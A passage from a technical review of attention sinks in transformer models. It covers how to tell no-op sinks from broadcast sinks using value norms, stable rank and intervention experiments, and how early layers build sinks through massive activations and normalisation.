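In a related version of the task, some positions had to pass through the whole block unchanged and the rest had to come out as zero, so the head had to add nothing at the first kind of position and cancel the residual vector at the second. The trained head gave the first token 99.29% of the attention from positions that had to stay unchanged and 1.22% from the others. After multiplication by the output matrix, the first token's value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary tokens. These differences are so large partly because the task gave the first token no content of its own and excluded it from the loss, which let the model turn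 it into a sink.

### A task that requires a message to all positions

In the second task, the model has to find one token and send its content to every position. The source $j^*$ is the token whose vector points furthest in a fixed direction, so it moves from one input to the next. The target at position $i$ is

$$y_i = x_i + \gamma R\,x_{j^*}$$

where $R$ is a fixed rotation and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the message. The model has two layers, with one head and a feed-forward block in each. This is broadcasting of input-specific content, although the source only has to send what it already holds and doesn't have to collect anything from other tokens first.

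In the model that Fesser and colleagues analysed in most detail, positions attended mainly to the source in the first layer and mainly to themselves in the second. Value norms were centred on about 5.5 for both sources and other tokens. The first layer's update had a stable rank of about 1, and the second layer's was higher. The query vectors of the receiving positions lined up along a common direction, and the source's key extended further along it than the other keys did, so the source could attract attention from all of them even though its position was not fixed.

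Another model trained on the same task split the roles between its layers differently. Both layers gave the source more than 90% of their attention and had substantial values there, but interventions showed that the message came from the second layer. A head can therefore look like a broadcaster without delivering the message being studied.

### Two groups of sinks in DINOv2-G

Fesser and colleagues plotted the value norm and stable rank of every sink they detected in DINOv2-G, the largest DINOv2 vision transformer, and found two groups. Most sinks in the early to middle layers had value norms below 0.2 times the baseline, as the no-op hypothesis predicts. Sinks in the deeper layers had ordinary value norms and updates with a stable rank of about 1, as the broadcast hypothesis predicts.

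The large vision transformer from OpenAI's CLIP also had both groups. In a version of DINOv2-G with four registers, the registers took over nearly all the attention that sinks had received, and the register sinks fell into the same two groups. Most had short value vectors, and a smaller number had value vectors of ordinary length and rank-one updates. Finding a sink on a register therefore isn't enough to tell whether the register stores anything for other positions to read.

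These results are good evidence that one trained model can contain both mechanisms. They are weaker evidence that the deeper sinks summarise the image, because a constant vector would give the same result. The intervention tests suggest that the payload does vary little between images.

The classification also depends on cutoffs. In other vision transformers, Fesser and colleagues counted a token as a sink if at least 90% of positions gave it at least half their attention. They called a sink no-op-like if its value norm was at most 0.2 times the average for the head's other tokens, and broadcast-like if it was at least 0.5 times that average. They didn't use stable rank for this count, even though it is most informative at such a loose attention threshold.

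In a vision transformer with 368 heads in the counted layers, the rule found 0.45 sinks per image, of which 0.25 were no-op-like, 0.09 broadcast-like and the rest in between. Requiring every position to meet the threshold, rather than just 90% of them, left only 0.02 of each kind per image. One or two unusual positions are evidently enough to disqualify most sinks, so both versions of the rule are worth trying before concluding that a model has no sinks.

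### The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B

The clearest example in a language model is the apostrophe head in the first layer of the causal model Gemma 7B. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) described the head, and Barbero and colleagues later measured its value norms. In the sequence BOS, "I", apostrophe, "m", the position of "m" attends to the apostrophe and all the other positions attend to BOS. BOS has the smallest value norm and the apostrophe the largest, so the head adds a large vector right after an apostrophe and very little at most other positions. The suppression task requires this same conditional behaviour.

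To do this, the head has to identify the token immediately before the current one. Gemma's rotary position encoding rotates parts of each query and key by angles that grow with position, quickly for some parts and slowly for others. The head appears to use the fast rotations to detect an apostrophe one place back and a band of slow ones to attend to BOS otherwise. *Round and Round We Go!* also proves that a simplified head with a single rotation speed can't keep nearly all its attention on a chosen token once the text is long enough. The default to BOS might therefore become less reliable in very long texts.

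Stable rank would probably be misleading for this head. The head is in the first layer and rotary encoding doesn't change the values, so every apostrophe has the same value vector. All the large rows of the head's output are close to multiples of that vector, and the rest are close to zero. The output's stable rank over a whole text should therefore be close to 1, which might wrongly suggest that the head broadcasts from BOS. Checking the value norm of BOS first, or computing the stable rank only over the positions that attend to BOS, avoids this error.

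### What studies of language models have measured

The full diagnostic measures both value norm and stable rank for each head. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have applied it to a language model, so the evidence for language models comes from studies that measured one of the two or something similar.

The value norm is the best-supported test. Fu and colleagues found that the first token's value norm was consistently close to zero in several models with ordinary attention. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) traces this to the value matrix, which maps the sink's fixed residual vector to nearly zero. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) found the same pattern in layer 1 of a robot control model that is given an instruction before it acts. BOS received 78% of the attention in that layer and had a value norm of 0.73. The median was 6.19 for the other language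 tokens and 12.50 for the image tokens, so the ratio of BOS's norm to either median is below the 0.2 cutoff. However, a small value norm in one layer doesn't imply a small one in another. In layer 0 of the same model, BOS had a value norm of 10.64 against an image median of 20.43, a ratio of 0.52.

The evidence that sinks in language models send out a shared vector is weaker than it looks. Su and colleagues cite a measurement made for the KVSink method, in which the sinks' contribution had very high cosine similarity from one token to the next in every head with sinks. They treat this as strong evidence that sinks act as a stable bias. But a single sink always contributes a multiple of its own value vector, so the similarity must be 1 even if that vector is negligibly short. The test is only informative for heads with several sinks. Stable rank is a harder test to pass because it uses the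 head's whole output.

It also helps to measure the length of that output. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 scores for finding idle heads in 14 causal models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They set the outputs of the selected heads to zero and checked how many they could silence while keeping accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU within 1% of the original. They could silence 4.61% of heads on average when they selected heads by attention to the first token, and 12.18% with the best of the other scores.

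The average length of a head's output, divided by the average for its layer, was the best score for 8 of the 14 models and among the top three for 13. The 12.18% is somewhat inflated because it uses the best score for each model separately, and in three models attention to the first token did slightly better. The difference was largest in OLMo-2 7B DPO, a fine-tuned model, where the best score allowed 20.60% of heads to be silenced, compared with 2.14% for first-token attention. Many idle heads evidently have no strong first-token sink. A head can also produce almost nothing by attending to several tokens with short value vectors, and a test that first looks for a single strongly attended token will miss it.

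A strong sink with a short value doesn't prove that the head is dispensable. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* reports that sink values in Qwen2.5-Omni are generally short. When heads were removed one at a time, removing one that gave the sink 78% of its attention lowered the AVHBench score by 3.91%, but removing another that gave it 76% raised the score by 1.36%. The paper concludes that the sink's value must carry something useful. That is possible, but removing a head also removes whatever it contributed through the roughly one quarter of its attention that went elsewhere, which could explain the difference just as well.

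Some sinks in language models also seem to have long value vectors. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to recognise false answers from how much attention sinks received in four causal models. Among the middle layers, the classifier relied most on those where the length of the attention output differed most between false and correct answers. They infer that the informative sinks are those with large value norms. The pattern didn't hold in every layer, and they note that it doesn't show causation. The strongest sink was almost always in the prompt and typically BOS, but weaker ones were often in the generated answer, where a token can have collected information from everything before it.

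Those later sinks are the best place to look for input-specific broadcasting in a causal model. For each text, you can find the strongest column, divide that token's value norm by the median for the other tokens, and compute the stable rank over the positions that give it at least half their attention. The value norms should be taken after the head's output matrix, as Kobayashi and colleagues did for BERT. The first few positions are best left out, because the causal mask leaves them few tokens to attend to. If the value norm is ordinary and the stable rank is near 1, you can then compare the value vector with the one from the same kind of token in other texts. This comparison is unnecessary for BOS in first position, because its value vector is always the same.

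## Testing the diagnosis by changing the sink

The value norm and stable rank describe what a head adds to the residual stream, but they don't show whether later layers depend on it. Testing this requires changing the sink, running the rest of the model and comparing the results.

### Four edits and what each can prove

Zhu and colleagues sort most sink interventions by whether they change how much attention the sink receives or what it carries. Fesser and colleagues use both kinds to diagnose sinks. The first three edits below change only the sink's value vector and keep every attention weight fixed.

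1. Set the value vector to zero. If the output hardly changes, the model didn't need the vector for this task. If it changes a lot, the model depends on the vector, though perhaps only on a part that is the same for every input.
2. Swap in the sink's value vector from another input, the donor. If the output moves towards what the donor's content would produce, the vector carries input-specific information.
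3. Swap in an ordinary token's value vector. A large change confirms that the attention on the sink is strong enough to pass on a message, and gives a yardstick for the other edits.
4. Remove the attention to the sink. Set each weight $A_{is}$ to zero and divide the other weights in the row by $1 - A_{is}$, so that they sum to 1 again. This tests whether the head needs the sink as a place to attend.

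The two mechanisms should respond differently. For position 4 in the earlier four-token example, the edits change the head's output by these lengths:

| Edit | Sink value (0.02, −0.01) | Sink value (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the value | 0.02 | 2.01 |
| Donor's sink value | About 0 | 0 if the payload never varies |
| Token 2's value | 1.78 | 0.90 |
| Remove the attention | 1.01 | 1.95 |

Zeroing separates the two cases best. Removing the attention changes the output in both cases, because the other three tokens then share all of the attention instead of 10% of it.

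You can also weaken attention to the sink gradually. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), a study of image generators, adds $\log \eta$ to the sink's score, where $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. This changes a weight $A$ to $\eta A / (\eta A + 1 - A)$, so a weight of 0.90 becomes 0.47 at $\eta = 0.1$. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) typically subtracts 10 from the score, which would reduce the same 0.90 weight to 0.0004.

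For the value edits, the change in the head's contribution at position $i$ should be exactly

$$\Delta o_i = A_{is}\, W_O\,(v_s^{\text{new}} - v_s^{\text{old}})$$

in the edited layer. Fesser and colleagues checked this before letting the change pass through the remaining layers. A mismatch would point to a mistake in the code. It is also worth making the same edit to an ordinary token, to see how much the model reacts to any disturbance.

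### Edits to a known no-op sink

In the no-op task, the positions that must stay unchanged give nearly all their attention to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero. Fesser and colleagues edited this sink. They then measured the mean squared error on the task and the root-mean-square change in the output for each type of position.

| Edit | Task error | Change where the head should do nothing | Change elsewhere |
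|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0187 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero the value | 0.0187 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Donor's sink value | 0.0187 | 0 | 0 |
| Donor's ordinary value | 0.5001 | 0.979 | 0.081 |
| Remove the attention | 0.1439 | 0.500 | 0.081 |

Replacing the sink's value with an ordinary one raised the error about 27-fold, mostly at the positions that attend to the sink. Attention to the sink can therefore transmit a large update, and the head normally adds almost nothing only because the sink's value is nearly zero. Removing attention to the sink also caused damage, because those positions then mixed in ordinary values.

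The donor swap is uninformative here because the first token's value vector is the same in every sequence. In a causal language model, BOS at the start of a text also has a constant value vector, so a null result from swapping that vector between two prompts isn't evidence for either mechanism.

### Moving a message from one input to another

The broadcast task is a better test of the donor swap because the source token and its content differ between sequences. Fesser and colleagues replaced the source token's value with the value of the donor sequence's source token, one layer at a time. They compared the result with the correct answer for the original sequence and with the answer that combines each position's original content with the donor's message.

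| Edit | Layer 1: error to own target | Layer 1: error to donor's target | Layer 2: error to own target | Layer 2: error to donor's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048 | 1.914 | 0.048 | 1.914 |
| Zero the source's value | 4.365 | 6.885 | 3.073 | 3.150 |
| Donor's source value | 0.102 | 1.868 | 1.949 | 0.230 |
| Donor's ordinary value | 0.255 | 1.888 | 2.013 | 2.123 |
| Remove the attention | 0.589 | 2.540 | 2.269 | 2.332 |
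| Zero an ordinary token's value | 0.055 | 1.924 | 0.049 | 1.915 |

In layer 2, the swap transferred the donor's message. The error relative to the donor's target fell from 1.914 to 0.230, and the average change across positions had a cosine similarity of 0.944 with the difference between the two messages. Swapping in an ordinary value from the donor changed the output about as much but didn't bring it closer to the donor's target, so the effect depended on the source's content.

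The same swap in layer 1 transferred almost nothing, with a cosine similarity of only 0.162. Yet the source received more than 90% of the attention in both layers, and zeroing its value did even more damage in layer 1 than in layer 2. Looking for the message by zeroing values would therefore have identified the wrong layer.

Fesser and colleagues report these edits in their appendix, for a different model from the one in their main text, where layer 1 does the broadcasting. So the swap doesn't directly confirm the payload in the main-text model, and each newly trained model needs its own test.

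### What the sinks in vision transformers pass on

Fesser and colleagues also edited sinks in pretrained vision transformers, which are bidirectional, and measured how much the patch representations changed in the final layer. For no-op-like sinks, the results matched those from the artificial task. Replacing the sink's value with zero, the head's average sink value, or a sink value from another image made little difference. Inserting an ordinary value or removing the attention changed the representations much more.

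Zeroing the values of broadcast-like sinks, or removing the attention to them, substantially changed the final representations. Replacing a sink's value with one from another image, or with the head's average sink value, had much less effect than replacing it with an ordinary value. Fesser and colleagues conclude that the sinks in the heads they tested broadcast largely the same content for every image.

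To see how these results fit together, write the sink's value for image $a$ as

$$v_s^{(a)} = m + u^{(a)}$$

where $m$ is the head's average sink value and $u^{(a)}$ is the part specific to the image. Zeroing removes both parts. Inserting the average removes only $u^{(a)}$, and swapping in the value from image $b$ replaces $u^{(a)}$ with $u^{(b)}$. If zeroing has a large effect and the other two edits have small ones, most of the effect comes from $m$. A head of this kind adds something like a learned bias, a vector the later layers rely on but which says almost nothing about the image.

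This is a serious problem for the idea that broadcast sinks generally collect a summary of the image and send it to every patch. It doesn't contradict Darcet and colleagues' probing results, because a head's value matrix can discard most of what a patch's state contains.

This result doesn't rule out image-specific messages. The part $u^{(a)}$ could be short and still carry something useful, such as whether the image contains an animal. The message could also travel through other heads. In layer 1 of the broadcast task, much as in these vision heads, zeroing the value was very disruptive, substituting an ordinary value was less so, and substituting a donor's source value was least disruptive. That model still transmitted input-specific content, but in the next layer. The size of the change alone can't show whether a vision transformer does the same. A stronger test would be to swap the sink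 value and check whether a classifier's prediction moves towards the donor image's class.

### A constant payload in a robot model

*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* found another payload that matters but hardly varies. In its robot control model, BOS comes before the images and the instruction, and the tokens that represent future actions can attend to all of them. For 15 initial states, the study edited BOS and measured the median change in the planned actions. Zeroing BOS's value changed the actions by 0.238, removing attention to BOS changed them by 0.036, and replacing its value with the one from another observation changed them by only 0.003.

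The edits point to a constant broadcast, although BOS's value was very short in layer 1, which alone would have suggested a no-op sink. Zeroing the value had almost seven times the effect of removing the attention, whereas in the no-op task it had far less effect than removing the attention. This may be partly because BOS's value isn't equally short in every layer.

The robot did better without this payload. Zeroing BOS's value raised the number of successful episodes from 107 to 140 out of 250, while the swap left it at 107. A second run gained 6 percentage points instead of 13. Two runs of the same unmodified policy can disagree on 7 to 11% of episodes, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but there is no sign that the constant payload was helping. A large effect from zeroing shows that a sink's payload affects the model's behavior, but not that the model must have it to perform well.

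### Zeroing the first token's value in language models

Swapping BOS between texts is pointless in a causal language model, but you can still zero the first token's value. Fu and colleagues zeroed it in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, first only in heads whose average attention to the first token exceeded 75%, then in all heads.

| Model | Heads edited | Average of nine benchmarks | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
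| Qwen3-8B | None | 70.36 | 75.42 | 87.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | Above 75% | 70.38 | 75.46 | 87.87 |
| Qwen3-8B | All | 64.10 | 50.27 | 87.57 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 66.91 | 79.05 | 82.41 |
| Qwen3-14B | Above 75% | 67.09 | 79.05 | 81.80 |
| Qwen3-14B | All | 65.90 | 74.67 | 81.73 |

Editing the strong sink heads did no harm, which is good evidence that they use the first token as a no-op sink. Editing all heads lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU score by 25 points, although Fu and colleagues call the drop from this edit negligible. The damage appeared only when the edit included heads with weaker sinks, so the first token evidently contributes something in those heads that the model uses. Maths scores on GSM8K barely moved, so a single benchmark could have missed the problem.

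### Removing whole heads

A blunter test is to set a head's entire output to zero, which also removes whatever the head takes from tokens other than the sink. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did this on two other benchmarks besides MMLU, which was described earlier, using the same 14 causal language models and choosing the heads separately for each input. The table shows the average share of heads they could zero within the same 1% limit on lost accuracy.

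| Benchmark | Chosen by attention to the first token | Chosen by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.61% | 12.18% |
| PIQA | 10.01% | 21.38% |
| WinoGrande | 6.90% | 14.45% |

PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, and WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. On all three benchmarks, using the other scores multiplied the number of removable heads by about two or more.

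The figures for single models are noisier than these averages. On PIQA, choosing heads by first-token attention allowed 31.30% of them to be removed in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct but none in the base model, although fine-tuning hardly changed the distribution of the heads' scores.

The comparison is also slightly biased against sinks. To select 15% of the heads in OLMo-2 7B Instruct on MMLU, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to lower the cutoff for average first-token attention to 0.077. A head that gives the first token 8% of its attention has no strong sink there, so evidence that the model needs such heads doesn't count against the no-op hypothesis.

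Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, tested heads with strong BOS sinks more directly by removing one head at a time from three causal models, Gemma-3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing the heads that attended most to BOS consistently had little effect on MMLU accuracy, while the effect of removing other heads varied more. In Llama's early layers, however, removing a head sometimes lowered accuracy even though BOS attention was also high there. They then removed many of the heads with the highest BOS attention at once.

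| Model | Pruning ratio | Average accuracy before and after | Perplexity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8% → 64.1% | 10.21 → 11.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9% → 64.3% | 17.31 → 19.87 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6% → 69.4% | 10.18 → 13.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 67.3% → 63.1% | 7.71 → 20.55 |

At 12.5%, accuracy fell by less than one point. At 25%, Llama lost about four points on average and 13 on MMLU, and its perplexity on ordinary text nearly tripled, so these heads matter more together than the single-head results suggested. Most of the accuracy tests only require the model to rank a few given answers, which it can do fairly well even when it has become much worse at predicting text.

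Whether a head is idle can also depend on the text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) studied a head in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, another causal model, that was dormant on Wikipedia text but active on GitHub text. Setting the head's values to zero considerably worsened the model's predictions on the GitHub text. Someone who tested the head only on Wikipedia text would have wrongly concluded that the model could do without it.

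### How these tests can mislead

Zeroing a value can push the model's activations outside their normal range. If a sink added roughly the same vector to every position throughout training, later layers were never trained without it, and they may fail for reasons unrelated to the information in the vector. This may be why zeroing did so much damage in layer 1 of the broadcast task, where substituting the source value from another sequence raised the error only from 0.048 to 0.102. Substituting the average sink value removes the input-specific part with less disruption.

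Removing attention to the sink increases every other weight in the row, tenfold if the sink had 90% of the attention and a hundredfold if it had 99%. Any damage may come from the other tokens' larger contributions rather than from the loss of the sink's value. A separate test that zeroes the value but leaves the attention in place helps distinguish the two. If zeroing the value is harmless and removing the attention isn't, the sink was keeping the other tokens' contributions small.

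Editing the sink's key has the same side effect, because the softmax gives the freed attention to other tokens. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* zeroed the dominant entry of the sink's key in its causal models. This largely removed the sink pattern but didn't improve performance.

Later layers can also compensate for an edit, or other heads may already supply the same thing, so a harmless result doesn't prove that the head did nothing. None of the studies above tested for compensation directly. You can look for it by measuring the change immediately after the edited layer and again at the output. If a large change shrinks between the two points, you can repeat the run with the later heads' outputs fixed at their original values. If the change then persists to the output, those heads were compensating.

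The test's result also depends on which outcome is measured. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* reports that editing the sinks' scores or values in text-to-image models changed the generated picture, but the picture still matched the prompt. A larger change also doesn't necessarily do more harm. In the robot model, the study replaced the values of either the first and last action tokens or two tokens near the start of the plan. With two of the three donors, replacing the first and last tokens altered the executed actions more than twice as much as replacing the two near the start, but it lowered the success rate by only 3 to 7 points, compared with 28.

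## How a network builds a sink

In most causal language models whose internals researchers have studied, the first few layers build the sink. They mark the first position, write a few very large values into its residual stream, and normalise the result into nearly the same vector for every text. Later heads turn that vector into a key that scores highly with most queries. The components that carry out these steps differ between models, as do the edits that remove the sink.

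### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few entries of the residual stream can be 100,000 times larger than the rest. In Llama 2 7B, these massive activations occur in only two of the 4,096 dimensions (1415 and 2533), and only at the starting token and the first period or line break. Their values hardly depend on the input, so Sun, Chen and colleagues described them as bias terms that the model can't do without. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that attention concentrates on these tokens only in the layers after the large values first appear.

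Sinks and massive activations appear at about the same depth. In Llama 2 7B, attention to the first token stays low until it jumps around layer 2, and *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that the length of that token's vector jumps at the same layer. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) concludes that sinks are a downstream consequence of massive activations. But the shared timing can't show that a model needs massive activations to have sinks, and later training experiments suggest that it doesn't need them.

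### Marking the first position

Under a causal mask, the first position attends only to itself, so each head outputs that token's own value vector. Every other position gets an average of several value vectors, and averaging vectors that point in different directions makes the result shorter. Peng and colleagues estimate the effect by assuming that all value vectors have length 1 and the same cosine similarity $\alpha$ to a common direction. If a position gives token $i$ the weight $p_i$, the expected squared length of the output is

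$$\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

At the first position the sum is 1, so the squared length is also 1. The squared length falls to 0.37 when $\alpha^2 = 0.3$ and attention is spread evenly over ten tokens. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B without BOS, the measured length was 0.87 at the first position, 0.82 at the second and 0.59 at index 64. Neighbouring positions differ little in length, so length alone is probably not enough to identify the first position. The first position's output also has a more consistent direction, because no other tokens are mixed in.

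Better evidence comes from creating a sink where there wasn't one. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Peng and colleagues blocked a token in the middle of a text from attending to anything before it, and the token became a sink. Increasing the variance of a token's attention output also turned it into a sink, but merely lengthening its vector did not.

A fixed BOS token gives the model a second way to identify the first position. Calculated from the averages that Peng and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 8B, the sink rate with BOS is about 37% in the first layer and 99% in the second. Without BOS, the rate is close to zero in both layers, and sinks start in the third. The model evidently identifies BOS from its embedding immediately, but needs two layers to identify an ordinary first token.

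*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* found no heads attending to BOS in the first two layers of its three models at any point in training, and argues that any theory of sinks should rule those layers out. That may hold for the three models, but it does not hold for Llama 3.1 8B with BOS.

### Writing the large values

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced massive activations in the Llama and Qwen families to one or two early feed-forward blocks. The block is in the second layer of Llama 2 7B and the seventh layer of Qwen3 8B. Sinks usually become common in Qwen3 8B at around that depth.

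These feed-forward blocks use a design called SwiGLU, which multiplies two projections of the input together. For the tokens that develop massive activations, the block's activation function leaves its input almost unchanged, so entry $k$ of the output is approximately quadratic:

$$y_k \approx h^{\top} S_k h \approx \lambda_k (s \cdot h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d \cos^2\theta$$

Here $h$ is the normalised input, with $d$ entries and length $\sqrt d$. The matrix $S_k$ comes from the block's weights, $\lambda_k$ is its one dominant eigenvalue, $s$ is the corresponding eigenvector, and $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $s$. An input with a cosine of 0.9 produces 324 times the output of one with a cosine of 0.05. The affected entries all have nearly the same $s$, so they become massive together and in almost fixed ratios.

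At the first position, the attention block reduces to a fixed linear map that turns almost any token towards $s$. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried every vocabulary item in first position in seven models, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of them produced massive activations. The exceptions were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had barely moved from their initial values. Periods and line breaks can reach the same direction later in a text because many early heads attend from these tokens mainly to themselves, much as the first token can attend only to itself.

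Later blocks add comparatively little to the affected entries, so the large values persist until one or a few of the last blocks add about the same amount with the opposite sign.

### What normalisation does to them

Attention doesn't receive these values at full size. Most current language models normalise each vector before every block, typically with

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \sqrt d\, \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

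Take two tokens with the vectors (3, −1, 2, 1) and (−2, 2, 1, −3), which have a cosine similarity of −0.55. If a feed-forward block adds (800, 0, −600, 0) to both, normalisation gives

$$(1.604, -0.002, -1.195, 0.002) \quad\text{and}\quad (1.600, 0.004, -1.201, -0.006)$$

The cosine similarity is now above 0.9999. Almost everything that distinguished the tokens is gone, and only the ratio of the two large entries is left. An addition a tenth as large would still give 0.998, so growth beyond a certain size makes hardly any difference.

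Training also turns large vectors less. Peng and colleagues show that a small change $\delta$ at right angles to $x$ moves the normalised vector by only $\delta / r$, where $r$ is the root mean square of the entries of $x$. The same update therefore turns the first position's long vector much less than an ordinary one, so heads throughout the network can learn to attend to a target whose direction stays nearly constant during training.

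### How keys and queries align

A head computes the sink's key from this nearly fixed vector. Only a few of the vector's entries are large, so the key is a combination of a few columns of the key matrix. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that sink keys usually occupy one or two dimensions. Most queries lie closer to the sink's key than to ordinary keys in heads with a sink, but not in other heads, even though the sink token's residual vector is the same.

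They illustrate this with t-SNE plots, which can distort distances, but their training experiments are more convincing. They trained Llama-style models, whose standard configuration had 7 billion parameters, and measured the share of heads that had a sink anywhere in the first half of a 64-token text. With 32 heads per layer, increasing the size of each head from 8 to 128 dimensions raised the share from 4.1% to 46.0%. The share also rose when they kept the total number of dimensions constant and used fewer, larger heads, from 11.0% with 512 heads of 8 dimensions to 52.1% with 16 heads of 256. Small heads apparently have too few dimensions to separate the sink's key from the other keys.

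For their suppression task, Fesser and colleagues derived a sink score of $\lambda_i\,\sigma\,\gamma_s / \sqrt{d_h}$, where $\lambda_i$ is the strength of the triggering feature, $\sigma$ is the leading singular value of the combined query–key matrix, $\gamma_s$ is the sink's activation, and $d_h$ is the size of the head. A model can raise the score by increasing $\sigma$ or $\gamma_s$. For example, if 999 other tokens all have a score of zero, the sink needs a score of about 9.1 to get 90% of the attention. With $d_h = 128$ and $\lambda_i = 2$, the product $\sigma\gamma_s$ must be about 51, which the model can reach with $\sigma = 1$ and $\gamma_s = 51$, or with $\sigma = 10$ and $\gamma_s = 5.1$.

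Fesser and colleagues derived this for a simplified head without normalisation, and they present the two routes as sufficient but not as the only ones. With RMSNorm, $\gamma_s$ refers to the normalised vector and can't exceed $\sqrt d$, which is 64 in Llama 2 7B (ignoring the learned scaling that follows). A massive activation brings $\gamma_s$ close to that limit. After that, only a larger $\sigma$ or stronger queries can raise the score.

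### Long runs of one word

If a model identifies the first position by its unmixed attention output, it should also treat any other position with an unmixed output as the first. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, found such a case while investigating why language models fail when asked to repeat a word many times.

Suppose a text has a short prefix followed by $n$ copies of one word. In the first layer, every copy has the same value vector $v$, because rotary position encoding changes only queries and keys. If the last copy gives the prefix a total weight of $\pi_n$, the head's output there is

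$$o_n = (1 - \pi_n)\, v + \pi_n\, r$$

where $r$ is the weighted average of the prefix's values. As the run gets longer, $\pi_n$ approaches zero and the output approaches $v$, exactly what the head would output if the word stood alone at the start. Yona and colleagues prove that the same convergence holds through all the layers.

In practice, the later copies developed vectors about as long as BOS's and attracted similar attention. This took about 450 repetitions in Llama 1 7B, 1,000 in Llama 2 7B, 1,200 in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B Instruct. In Llama 2 7B, the neurons responsible are numbers 7890 and 10411 in the second layer's feed-forward block, the same block that Sun, Canziani and colleagues identified. Setting these neurons' output to zero greatly shortened both BOS's vector and the repeated words' vectors.

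This is good evidence that the model detects isolation rather than position itself. It also fits the earlier finding that a text made of one repeated token has no first-token sink in these models. But the account is incomplete, because some words, such as "dust", never became sinks in Llama 2 however often they were repeated, and the other models didn't pick out the first token the way Llama 2's first layer does.

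### Sinks without massive activations

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested whether sinks depend on massive activations by changing one part of their 7-billion-parameter model at a time and training each version on 100 billion tokens.

| Version | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
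| The same, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| Each entry squashed separately instead of normalisation | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| GeLU feed-forward blocks instead of SwiGLU | 69.3% | 3,369 | 10.1 |
| Attention blocks instead of feed-forward blocks | 73.9% | 637 | 10.8 |
| No weight decay | 33.8% | 12,275 | 10.4 |

Changing the normalisation reduced the largest activation by a factor of 7 to 41, but sinks stayed about as common or became more common. Without weight decay, activations tripled while sinks became rarer. The version without feed-forward blocks built up its large values gradually over many layers, so SwiGLU makes this buildup efficient but isn't necessary for it.

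These results don't contradict the finding that sinks follow massive activations in existing models. A trained Llama model may well depend on its massive activations, even though another model can learn to build sinks without them. In the version with entry-by-entry squashing, the first token was still the sink, but the study doesn't establish how the model singled it out without massive activations.

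Which layers have the large values also depends on the architecture. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examined causal models in which most layers use a form of attention that takes less compute and has no softmax. When ordinary attention layers were rare, massive activations appeared as isolated spikes just before them. When ordinary attention layers were more common, the spikes joined into the usual plateau. The token-by-token evidence comes from a single eight-token example, but it fits the idea that the network produces these values for the attention layers to use.

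### Training a model to form its sink sooner

Peng and colleagues trained models with about 1.4 billion parameters to see how the position-zero circuit develops. After 20 billion tokens, the sink rate was 36% in a model trained with BOS and 10% in one without. After 100 billion, it was 77% with BOS and 80% without. They argue that during training the first position must both become the sink and predict the second token. If BOS always comes first, the best prediction is the same for every text, and the model learns it quickly. Otherwise, the best prediction depends on the first word, and learning it keeps interfering with forming the sink.

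They then tried two ways of removing the conflict. One leaves the prediction at BOS out of the training loss. The other reserves 16 entries of the residual stream for the first position. Those entries are zero at every other position, and the remaining entries are zero at the first position. The table gives the sink rate and the average accuracy on six benchmarks after 20 billion tokens.

| Learning rate | Standard | No loss at BOS | Reserved entries |
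|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 54%, 52.3% | 51%, 53.9% | 71%, 54.6% |
| 0.0004 | 68%, 53.4% | 55%, 53.9% | 75%, 55.4% |
| 0.0005 | 33%, 54.0% | 57%, 55.4% | 76%, 55.9% |

Reserving entries produced more sinks even though the vectors at the first position were much shorter, further evidence that sinks don't need massive activations. Accuracy improved with both methods, and Peng and colleagues conclude that forming the sink earlier helps, but the table doesn't support this very well. Leaving out the loss at BOS lowered the sink rate at two of the three learning rates and still raised accuracy. Of the three standard models, the one with the fewest sinks was the most accurate. The sink rate is also unstable at this stage. It was 36% in one standard model and 54% in a slightly wider one trained at the same learning rate.

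By 100 billion tokens, the advantage had disappeared. Averaged over the last three checkpoints, the standard model scored 61.6%, and the models using either method scored between 61.3% and 61.7%.

### The circuit in GPT-2

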